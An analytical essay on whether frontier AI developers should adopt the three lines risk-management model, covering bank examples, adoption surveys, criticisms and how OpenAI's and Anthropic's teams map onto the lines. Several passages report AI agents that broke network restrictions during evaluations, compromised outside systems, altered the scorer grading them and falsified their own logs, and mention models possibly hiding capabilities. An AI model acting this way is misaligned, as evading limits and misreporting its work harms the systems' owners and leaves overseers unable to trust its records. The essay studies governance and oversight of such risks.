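# The three lines model for frontier AI developers

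## How the three lines model works

The three lines model divides risk management inside an organization among three groups. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and manage the risks it creates. Specialists elsewhere in management form the second line. They advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its handling of risk. Internal auditors form the third line. They answer to the board of directors rather than to executives, and tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their work well.

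The three lines model is best known from banking, where regulators recommend it. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed it for companies that build state-of-the-art AI systems, because it is not always clear who in these companies is responsible for managing the risks.

### Actors, lines and relationships

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, publishes the standard version of the model. The current text, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, dates from July 2020 and names four actors. The governing body, which is the board of directors or its equivalent, is accountable to stakeholders for overseeing the organization and decides how much risk the organization should accept. Management runs the organization and contains both the first and second lines. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management and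 examines governance and the handling of risk. External assurance providers, such as the firm that audits the accounts, add a further check when the law requires one or when the board or management asks for it.

Three kinds of relationship connect these actors. The board delegates responsibility to management, gives it direction and money, and sets up and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit report to the board separately. They also coordinate with each other to avoid duplicating work or missing a risk that each assumed the other had covered. Auditors who never spoke to managers would risk auditing the wrong things, so the IIA adds that independence "does not imply isolation".

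A line is a role and need not match a unit on the organization chart. All three lines work at the same time, despite their numbering. The first line includes human resources and building services, even though their work does not centre on risk. One team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. Internal audit does not have this freedom. If its head also takes charge of legal compliance, for example, internal audit can no longer give independent assurance about compliance, and the IIA wants a qualified third party to provide that assurance instead.

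### One loan, three lines

BaFin's *Internal control system* (2018), a market survey by the German financial regulator, describes the arrangement in banks, where business units check their own processes, a compliance function monitors them, and internal auditors inspect.

A furniture maker asks its bank for €2 million to build a second workshop. A loan officer studies the accounts, estimates the chance of default, sets an interest rate and takes the building as security. Her unit earns the interest and bears any loss, so it owns the risk. After the bank pays out the loan, she has to monitor the repayments and act if the furniture maker falls behind.

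The bank's credit risk team wrote the rules she works under, including a cap on lending to any one industry and a method for valuing property. A member of that team reads in her file that she expects the bank could sell the building within three months, but he thinks a year is more likely. She must shrink the loan, ask for more security or defend her estimate. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a more senior executive. The reviewer never takes over the loan. The IIA holds that the first line stays responsible for managing risk even where a statute gives the second line its own route to the board.

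Internal audit takes no part in the decision. A year later, the auditors review a sample of loans that includes this one. They check whether loan officers followed the valuation method, whether the method was any good, and whether the credit risk team's objections ever changed an outcome. Suppose they find that executives overruled the team in nine out of ten disputes during the last week of each quarter, when bonuses depend on volume. The pattern wouldn't be visible in any single loan file. The loan officer has no reason to look for it, and the risk reviewer may not want to draw attention to how often he is overruled. The auditors report it to the board's audit committee.

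### Why the reviewer cannot also be the auditor

Although the credit risk reviewer is competent and knows the loans well, the board needs someone else to judge whether the valuation method is sound, because his team wrote it. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), the predecessor of the current text, argues that second-line functions "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board because they may step in and change the controls themselves.

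In 2020 the IIA said that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board is therefore still second line. This reporting line is useful, and the IIA approves of it, but it does not make a risk team an internal audit function.

Managing a risk means making decisions and living with the results. Challenging means testing those decisions while there is still time to change them, which requires enough expertise to spot a bad assumption and enough standing to make someone deal with it. Assurance is an evidence-based statement about whether both activities work, made by someone who took no part in either. In its September 2024 reissue, the IIA added that this statement compares the matter under review with "established criteria". An auditor can compare the furniture maker's file with a written valuation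 method, but where nobody has written down what good practice would be, the auditor can offer little more than an opinion.

The IIA applies the word "assurance" to management's reports about itself as well as to internal audit's reports, though it considers internal audit's the most objective. In the stricter sense of the word, a company's statement that its own safeguards work is a management report rather than assurance, however careful it may be.

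### What a part-time board can find out

Outside directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Most of what they know about the company comes from executives, and much of it concerns how well those executives are doing. This can go wrong even when nobody lies. An executive preparing papers for a board meeting must leave nearly everything out, and she may naturally omit a subordinate's worry that she considers settled. Directors can hardly question what the papers leave out. In some countries the chief executive may also sit on the board or even chair it, which narrows the board's view further.

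The IIA's remedy is a second channel to the board that executives do not control. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit. It also approves the audit plan and budget, receives the reports, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. Without these arrangements, an auditor whose job depends on the chief executive would have a reason to soften findings, and a chief executive who controls the audit plan could keep auditors busy where there is little to find. Auditors also need free access to people and data, because otherwise the second channel would carry the same selection of facts as the first.

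The IIA still allows the chief audit executive to report to a senior manager "for administrative purposes", but it does not specify what those purposes include.

### From "lines of defense" to "lines"

Nobody has established where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. He places the first explicit mention in 2003, probably in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl, although the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, had suggested something similar in 1999. The IIA claimed in a December 2018 announcement that organizations had been using the model for more than 20 years (*IA Launches Global Review of "Three Lines of Defense"*, published by Corporate Compliance Insights). Organizations may have used the model before it had a name.

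The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular. Risk management failures had helped cause the crisis, so regulators paid more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees. They also began to recommend the three lines, as the Basel Committee did in 2012. The IIA issued its own position paper in January 2013, with a diagram adapted from European guidance on company law. In that version, the first line owns risks, the second oversees them and the third provides independent assurance. The lines serve the board and senior management, who are not part of any line.

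The IIA took public comments from June to September 2019 before revising the model, according to Accounting Today's *IIA proposes update to Three Lines of Defense audit model* (2019). More than 2,000 individuals and organizations contributed, according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. The new version, released on 20 July 2020, dropped "of defense" from the name. The IIA (2020) explained in its press release that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

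The new name was the most visible change and probably the least important. The board became an actor within the model, with its own duties. Six general principles replaced the advice to structure risk and control processes according to the three lines. Outside auditors and regulators became an actor in the model but not a numbered line. The IIA had been willing to count them as additional lines in 2013, and Arndorfer and Minto (2015) had made them a fourth line in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*.

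The Chartered IIA, the institute for Britain and Ireland, told its members in *Explained* that the changes "are not radical". That seems right for internal audit, whose position hardly moved, but less obviously right for the second line. In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and it reserved combining them for exceptional situations, especially in small organizations. Since 2020 it has allowed any organization to blend the first and second lines. Yet a UK parliamentary commission had already concluded in 2013 that the model failed in banks partly because the lines were blurred, as the Chartered IIA recounts in *Risk management and internal audit*. A company can now follow the published model while the same team builds a product and reviews its risks, so one has to look at the company's own arrangements to know whether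 anyone really challenges the builders.

### How many organizations use it

The figure that Schuett gives for adoption is 75%, from a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries. It comes from Huibers, in *Combined Assurance*, and it needs some unpacking. The 14,518 are everyone who took the survey. Only 11,255 people answered on this point, and a fifth of them did not know the model. Huibers left those people out, so the 75% describes the remaining 9,093. It is also a sum of three different answers:

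| Answer, among the 9,093 who knew the model | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows the model, with internal audit as the third line | 56% |
| Follows the model, but the second and third lines are not clearly distinct | 13% |
| Follows the model, but internal audit acts as the second line | 6% |

Including respondents who had never heard of the model, about 61% worked at organizations that followed it in some form, and about 45% worked at organizations that followed it with internal audit as the third line.

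Even these numbers probably overstate how widely the model is used. The IIA's research foundation ran the survey online and recruited through the institutes' mailing lists, websites and social media, so the respondents were auditors in touch with the body that promotes the three lines. According to Sobel's *Who Owns Risk?*, which draws on the same survey, a third of them worked in finance and insurance. The survey was unlikely to reach organizations without internal auditors, and it could count an organization with many auditors several times. Schuett's conclusion that most listed companies have implemented the model is therefore stronger than the survey supports.

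Sobel also reports figures that raise doubts about what a "yes" means in practice. Among 2,709 chief audit executives, only 53% said that their organization had formal risk management in place. The share was 74% in finance and insurance and 45% in all other industries combined. The 75% comes from a different set of respondents, so the comparison is rough, but an organization without formal risk management is unlikely to have a working second line.

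A later survey points to wider use in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model* (Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues, 2020) draws on answers from 415 chief audit executives there. Schuett reports that 88% of them had implemented the model, as had 96% of those at financial institutions. He dates the survey to 2021, but it must have taken place before the article went online in September 2020. Chief audit executives head the third line, so they have a stake in the model they were describing.

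In 2022 Schuett found no mention of the three lines model in the big technology companies' filings with the US securities regulator, although all of these companies seemed to have an internal audit function. He also found no public signs of the model at the smaller AI laboratories.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety rules

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. One general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so the risks spread over many fields. A bank has decades of records on how often furniture makers default, but a developer that has just finished training a model does not yet know everything the model can do, and the people who know most about it are the researchers who built it. Research is also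 a much larger share of a developer's work than of a bank's, which makes "products and services to clients" an awkward description of the developer's first line.

Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who in the company decides. Developers began issuing these policies in 2023 under various names; Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework might provide, for instance, that if a model can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company must, before release, protect the model against theft to a stated standard and block certain requests. In the three lines model, a safety framework resembles the bank's lending rules. It sets limits for the first line and, if it is worded precisely enough, can give a reviewer or an auditor a written standard to check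 against.

To apply a framework of this kind, a company has to find out what its model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as assist a cyberattack. Testers might put the model in a closed computer network, tell it to break into a protected machine and count how often it succeeds. They then compare the result with the threshold in the framework. Success is fairly strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have needed better instructions, better tools or more attempts. The testers' effort and judgment can therefore determine whether a model appears to fall below a threshold, much as the loan officer's guess about the sale of a building determines whether a loan appears safe.

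## The case for and against the model in AI companies

Schuett wants AI companies to challenge and audit their testers' judgments, much as banks do with their loan officers' judgments. He acknowledges that his argument rests on plausibility rather than data.

### Proposals from 2017 to 2026

Several people had the idea of applying the model to AI before Schuett, though none developed it far. The IIA published a three-part framework for auditing AI in 2017 and 2018, but Schuett notes that the three lines play no key role in it. Nunn (2020) suggested the model in a short passage about discrimination by algorithms, and Rao and Golbin gave it a short section in a 2021 PwC blog post. Ord (2021) wanted the UK government, rather than companies, to use three lines to manage extreme risks.

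In a December 2022 preprint, published in *AI & Society* in 2023, Schuett described who would do what inside an AI company under the model and considered whether it would reduce harm to the public. He then focused on the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which added a role for auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers and a franker account of what can go wrong.

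*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, reproduces most of the three lines model without naming it. Senior managers own particular risks. A chief risk officer, supported by a central risk function, advises and challenges those managers but must not make the risk decisions. Internal and external auditors test whether this arrangement works, and the board oversees management. The framework separates the managers who own risks from the people who challenge them more strictly than the IIA's current text does.

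Campos and colleagues also try to supply the written standard that reviewers and auditors need. They want a company to state how much risk it will tolerate and to pair each warning sign with a required safeguard. In their hypothetical example, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must reach a set level of security. A reviewer can check whether the company has reached that level, but they concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that the level keeps the risk within the stated limit.

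In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turned Schuett's case for auditors into four practical choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit and what information they may see.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites both of Schuett's articles, but other 2026 proposals rely more on outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third-party audits of safety and security practices. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues call for a named person responsible for every consequential decision and an independently funded supervisor who can halt certain actions.

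### Gaps between teams

Schuett's first argument is about coordination. Many teams at an AI company handle some part of its risk, and a risk can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for it, because two teams each assume the other is, or because the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time. The company may then leave that risk out of its assessment, judge the total risk acceptable and release a system without the precautions it needed.

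Suppose a security team guards a model against theft while an evaluation team tests what customers could do with it. It may be unclear whether either team is responsible for what the model might do on the company's own network before release. Such a gap is plausible, since Gomez and colleagues observe that the outside checks developers currently buy mostly leave out the risks of internal use before release. Under the three lines model, the research lead who runs the model internally would be responsible for those risks, specialists would help her manage them, and internal auditors would look for anything the others had missed.

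One could object that gaps in risk coverage are rare or concern only minor risks. Schuett replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, contains many entries, some classed as severe, and that such gaps plausibly contributed to a few. This reply is weak because incidents have many causes, and he knows of no public data that link them to unclear responsibilities.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief from a UN-mandated scientific panel, add that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in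 July. We can't tell from this whether unclear responsibility caused the two-month delay, but it is hard to argue that a leading developer notices every important problem.

Schuett also considers the objection that able and willing people matter more than any structure. He replies that neither is enough without the other. This is a stronger claim than he needs, since good people surely find some gaps without a formal model. He only needs to show that the model improves their chances. In the preprint he called it "likely" that the model would uncover some gaps, and in the journal version he called it "plausible", so he seems to have become a little more cautious.

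Assigning owners also has a limit, because a company can only assign the risks it has thought of. To find others, Campos and colleagues add a step in which testers attack the model without a fixed list of dangers. The company then enters what they find in a register, with a named owner for each risk.

### Safeguards that only look good on paper

Schuett's second argument, which he counts among the best reasons to adopt the model, is that people whose main job is to look for failures in risk management should find some that others overlook. They report these failures to the board, which presses managers to fix them. A company may have a procedure for every risk and still be badly protected. For example, it may rely on a single list of dangers, fail to foresee that someone will steal an unreleased model, or worry most about the risks its staff most easily remember. Someone may also fill in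 the wrong line of the risk register.

His later article applies this to dangerous-capability evaluations. The company may never have run the relevant test, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour. The people who run the tests have often built the model and want to release it. A model might even hide its capabilities. An internal auditor could examine how the company chose its tests and sit in when staff interpret the results.

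The OpenAI incident suggests that practices can fail even where much is at stake. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Safety frameworks depend on evaluations, and this one failed in cybersecurity, one of the fields in which developers fear severe harm. The incident weakens the objection that practices fail mainly where little is at stake because companies test their most advanced models with great care. Schuett would not rely on that argument in less obvious cases but allowed that it might hold in obvious ones, a concession that now looks too generous.

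A company might also object that it already has the equivalent of internal audit. Schuett accepted that some employees did similar work, but as far as he knew, it was not their main responsibility and they were not independent of management. Later evidence mostly supports him. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on internal audit of AI risk and gave 7 of them zero and the other 5 more than zero. The ratings cover only published frameworks, so they could miss an auditor whom a company never mentions.

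Perhaps the nearest equivalent that Schuett mentions is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose mandate is to show how the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail. That work is valuable and difficult, but narrower than judging whether the company's whole system of risk management works.

The second argument therefore holds up well for finding faults, but fixing them is less certain because it requires a board that will act on what it hears.

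### Independent information for the board

The third argument is that internal audit would give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives. Schuett thinks this matters because directors have powers almost nobody else has, such as dismissing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety or blocking a partnership with the military. His later article describes how the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account.

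Schuett sees three drawbacks to relying on outside auditors for the information that internal audit provides: they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive material from them, and their audits usually capture a single moment. He concludes that external audit should complement internal audit rather than replace it.

All three drawbacks depend on how companies treat outsiders, and that may be changing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access, and that OpenAI promised to do the same. Someone with that access would have plenty of context and could watch events as they happen. Gomez and colleagues include a fully outsourced internal audit function among the options. Directors need somebody who has a duty to report to them and whose access executives cannot restrict, whoever employs that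 person. Schuett's conclusion still seems right for now, partly because there are too few outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists increasing the supply of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the main challenges for third-party audits.

A more awkward objection comes from other industries, where people often complain that internal auditors arrive too late and side with the managers they are supposed to check. In his first article, Schuett answered that these problems depend on how a company sets up internal audit and whom it hires, rather than being inherent in it. In the second, he writes that staying independent is an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function, and he recommends external auditors as a complement. The second account is more convincing, since a problem that every function faces is not just the result of poor set-up. It weakens the claim that internal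 audit can serve as the board's reliable ally.

The same article discusses the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, some of those directors had to resign instead. Schuett uses the case to show that gaps in a board's knowledge can have serious consequences, and sensibly declines to guess what an internal auditor would have changed. But the directors did use their power to dismiss Altman, and the decision did not last. Better evidence might have helped them defend it, though it would not have removed the pressure from employees and the public.

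### Side benefits

Schuett lists four further benefits but gives most of them little weight. The model could stop teams from duplicating work, but where a catastrophe is possible he would rather have too much coverage than too little. It could make a company look responsible, but most people have never heard of it. Regulators and courts might notice that a company uses it. It could also help with hiring, since risk managers from banks or airlines would find the structure familiar, but he doubts that this would decide whether anyone took a job.

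He is least sure about the model's effect on borrowing costs. Rating agencies tend to favour companies with formal risk management, and a better rating means cheaper credit. In 2022 he expected no meaningful effect for research laboratories but thought this would change once they raised more money through loans and bonds. By October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A listing could matter more than cheaper credit, because some exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, require listed companies to have an internal audit function, as Campos and colleagues point out.

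### Criticisms from banking

Arndorfer and Minto, who wanted to give banks a fourth line, identified four weaknesses in the three lines model. Banks reward risk-takers in the first line for profit more than for caution. The second line works too close to them and picks up their attitudes. The second line also often lacks the skill to challenge them. Finally, the quality of internal audit depends on the people who do it.

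All four apply to AI companies, and the first is probably worse there. A loan officer may want her bonus, but her bank does not usually think it must finish a product before its rivals or lose its place in the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe developers who can slow their own work but not anyone else's. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Directors who oversee commitments on that scale have much the same interest in releasing products as the engineers do, and rearranging the lines inside the company doesn't change that.

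Schuett grants that the criticisms deserve attention but says they do not call the whole model into question, and that the model has improved over the years. This defence is too quick, because the 2020 revision made a dependent second line easier to defend by letting companies blend it with the first. His later article partly answers the criticism about incentives. In it, he says that developers should not assess their own work and that he expects regulation will eventually be necessary.

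The shortage of expertise affects both lines that are supposed to check the builders. A second-line reviewer may know less about a new model than the researchers who trained it. Schuett sees few candidates for the third line who understand both AI and internal audit.

Another complaint, reported by Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), whom Schuett cites, is that when several people are in charge, nobody really is. Critics fear that each line will relax because two others are watching. This is almost the reverse of Schuett's argument about gaps, which is that the model makes clear who has which job, though both things can happen in the same company. To guard against such complacency, Schuett advises companies not to split responsibility for AI risk between executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and demand a named individual for every consequential decision, with a record of who objected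 beforehand and who overruled them.

Their comparison is with a rocket launch, where controllers at every station answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Involving many people does no harm there because each can stop the launch. When a second-line reviewer can only advise, it is easier for everyone, including the reviewer, to treat his approval as a formality.

The model could also delay releases, as Schuett acknowledges. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks internal auditors would presumably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He suggests that a delay may even benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But such mistakes are a matter for product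 testing, and it is not obvious that an auditor of risk management would have caught them. The delay is a serious drawback because Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and two extra months would take up more than half of it. A developer will accept such a delay only if it cares about the auditors' findings or if a regulator insists.

The last familiar criticism is that information gets filtered on its way up. Zhivitskaya (2015), in a doctoral thesis on risk oversight since the financial crisis, observed that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Campos and colleagues describe the same process at each level of management, where people have reasons to pass on good news, so senior executives may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. Internal audit can partly correct this, since auditors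 can bypass the hierarchy and look at the original records. At an AI company, however, those records may be unreliable too, because agents can falsify them, as agents at OpenAI did with their logs. Auditors would therefore need records that the agents cannot alter, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want the monitoring system, never the agent, to log what the agent did for this reason.

### Evidence on effectiveness

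Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risks to an acceptable level, keeps managers and directors aware of them, or helps a company obey the rules. The closest thing to a test of the wider model is Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022), which covered the 500 largest companies in Denmark. It found that companies which followed first-line and second-line practices more closely also had better financial results. But financial results don't measure safety, and prosperous companies may simply have more money to spend on risk managers.

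There is more research on internal audit. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample is small, and the study measured perceived risk. Selection is also a problem, because auditors commonly plan their work around the largest risks, and a unit in unusual trouble this year will often be in less trouble next year whether or not it is audited. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and with better prevention and detection of fraud. Perhaps the most relevant study for AI developers is Steinbart and colleagues (2012), cited by Schuett, which found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security.

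These are reasons to take internal audit seriously, but they offer little evidence about the second line or how the three lines work together. Nobody seems to have provided that evidence since. In the 2024 revision of his later article, Schuett still hoped that once an AI company had set up internal audit, researchers would study it.

He offers three explanations for the lack of evidence: researchers cannot assign corporate structures at random, companies implement the model in different ways, and scholars have an incentive to study profits. In a footnote, he credits the second explanation to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He adds that findings from other industries might not carry over to AI companies, given their focus on research and the breadth of their risks. In his view, the useful question is how to implement the model well.

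That is reasonable advice for a manager, but it makes the model very hard to refute. Banks that had three lines still failed, but Schuett treats this as weak evidence against the model because they may have implemented it badly. If every failure can be blamed on bad implementation, defenders need to say beforehand what good implementation would achieve. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many it stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most important. They warn that a high number of stopped decisions may mean either that reviewers are alert or that earlier controls are poor. Even so, a second line that had changed no decision in two years would need to explain why.

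### Rejecting the model or doubting its execution

Few people seem to have responded in print to the idea of using the three lines model at AI companies. Nobody at a frontier AI developer appears to have argued publicly for or against it, and risk professionals have mostly debated the model's use in banks.

Some of those professionals want to replace the model. Leech and Hanlon (2016) proposed "five lines of assurance", which give the board and the chief executive a larger role. Arndorfer and Minto would keep the three lines and add their fourth. Davies and Zhivitskaya call the model's effectiveness untested, but they don't call for abandoning it and consider it the most carefully articulated system of risk management so far.

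Writers on AI have mostly criticized the conditions surrounding the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that arise because people apply risk management badly from those that arise because traditional methods do not fit. It places the question of how much risk is acceptable in the second group. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks indicate that harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it would be. A reviewer at an aircraft manufacturer can therefore check whether a design meets a set limit, while a reviewer at an AI company may have to argue about what the limit should be, which better implementation of the three lines won't settle.

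Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that organizations sometimes adopt a structure because it makes them look legitimate, then carry on as before. A committee, for example, may exist without influencing anything. For the three lines model, this is a doubt about execution, which a company could answer by showing decisions that changed as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues also demand an outside supervisor who can stop a training run or a release. This is a more fundamental objection, because it implies that a company should not have the final word on its own risks, however well it organizes its risk management.

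Some of the most pessimistic statements from AI laboratory staff are about science rather than organization. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Internal auditors could not supply that plan, but they could make sure the board heard it was missing from someone other than the chief executive, and the board might then decide to wait.

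## Which teams at AI developers would form each line

Many people at frontier AI developers, including Hubinger's team, are employed to study what could go wrong. Which line a team belongs to depends on what it has the authority to decide and whom it answers to, not on whether its name includes a word such as "safety" or "alignment".

### Schuett's sample organization chart

In Schuett's 2022 chart of an AI company, the lowest level of the first line is the person who runs a single project. At a research laboratory, this is a research lead, and at a large technology company, it is the manager of an AI product. If AI is only part of a product, it is the person who leads work on that part. Schuett gives the example of WaveNet, a speech model that Google used in its Assistant. The WaveNet research lead would hold the lowest level of responsibility for the model's risks. Above the project leads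 are managers of whole areas, such as gaming or reinforcement learning, and at the top is the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer.

Schuett expects these people, including research leads, to do a good deal of risk work themselves rather than leave it all to a safety team. This work includes searching databases of past incidents, estimating how likely and how severe a failure would be, restricting access to a model where necessary, and telling the board how much risk remains.

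The second line consists mainly of a risk management team and a legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The legal and compliance team reports to a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer. Second-line staff draft policies, train researchers, and monitor the first line using indicators such as the number of incidents or the share of employees trained. The third line is internal audit, led by a chief audit executive.

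Schuett advises large technology companies to add AI to the duties of their existing risk teams, which worry mostly about lawsuits and reputation. Setting up a separate AI risk team could blur who is responsible. Research laboratories usually have no risk team, so they would have to create one or give the work to people in other teams. For internal audit, a large company can assign some of its auditors to AI, while a laboratory has to find its first auditor.

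This distinction is out of date. In 2022, Schuett described OpenAI as a medium-sized research laboratory. By October 2026, Anthropic, which had been a similar laboratory, had an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A company of that size can afford every team on the chart, even if it still has habits from its years as a laboratory.

### A test for sorting teams

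The definitions of the lines suggest sorting teams by their role in a given decision, such as whether to release a model. A team that makes the decision is in the first line. A team that advises on it or challenges it from within management is in the second line. A team that later tells the board whether everyone else did their job is in the third line. The directors who oversee the whole arrangement are the governing body, which is not one of the lines.

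Schuett uses the legal team as an example of a team that could belong to either the first or second line. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on medical records, and a company lawyer writes an opinion that this would probably break data protection law. The lawyer is second line if the research lead may go ahead anyway, but first line if the company has made her responsible for ensuring that the project complies with the law, even though her training and team are the same in both cases.

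The test applies to each decision separately, so the same department can belong to different lines for different decisions. For example, the lawyers might decide the terms of a data licence but only advise on the model's release. This is acceptable, but it is a problem if one team has two roles in the same decision, such as approving a release and then assuring the board that the approval was sound.

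The test is harder to apply to reviewers who can veto a release. Schuett puts lawyers in the second line only if they have no decision power, and on a strict reading any reviewer with a veto would move to the first line. That reading can't be quite right, because critics of the model already complain about a second line that has no power to stop things. It seems better to place reviewers in the first line only if they can approve a release on the company's behalf, since that makes them responsible for the result. A reviewer who can only block a release has not taken over the project and can still judge it from some distance.

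### OpenAI

OpenAI keeps advice and decisions fairly separate. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. For this decision, the advisory group is the second line and the leadership is the first. But the group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, so a member may review a model that their own department has worked on.

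In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The team supplies much of the evidence for decisions that other people make, which suggests that it belongs in the second line, provided the testers do not also build the models.

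OpenAI's lawyers have a larger role than lawyers do in Schuett's chart. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and it relies on legal and compliance reviews to keep its risk management in line with the framework. The legal function also determines which updates the framework needs. This is second-line work, similar to that of a bank's credit risk team. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year, but it does not assign the assessment to anyone independent of the people who maintain the framework. The result would therefore be a management report rather than assurance.

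The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, has a Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. This power belongs to the governing body, not to any of the three lines. For the purposes of EU law, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee the most serious risks. An internal auditor at OpenAI might therefore need to inform two boards.

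OpenAI announced this version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its roles may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

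### Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, specialists inside the company assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Afterwards they send their decision to the board, with the report and the colleagues' comments.

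The specialists and their critics therefore look like second line, and the two people who decide look like first line. The comments go to the board with the report, so directors can see objections that the chief executive did not accept. This gives them some of the information an internal auditor would otherwise have to find. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and may object, but none of them is assigned to do so.

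Anthropic might argue for going ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models already pose much the same danger and its own would add little. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, correctly treats this as additional oversight. But it also makes directors jointly responsible for the decision, so it is harder for them to judge later whether it was a good one.

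Members of Anthropic's trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

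Despite these powers, the trust is a governance body rather than a third line, because its trustees do not inspect anything. Much like outside directors, they act on regular briefings from the company, so they would need internal audit too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He means this as a criticism, but governance is the trust's proper role in the three lines model. More worryingly, he reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

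Below the trust, the board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the full board, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, is a director. An auditor who finds problems with management would therefore do better to report them to the committee than to the chair.

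### Google DeepMind and Meta

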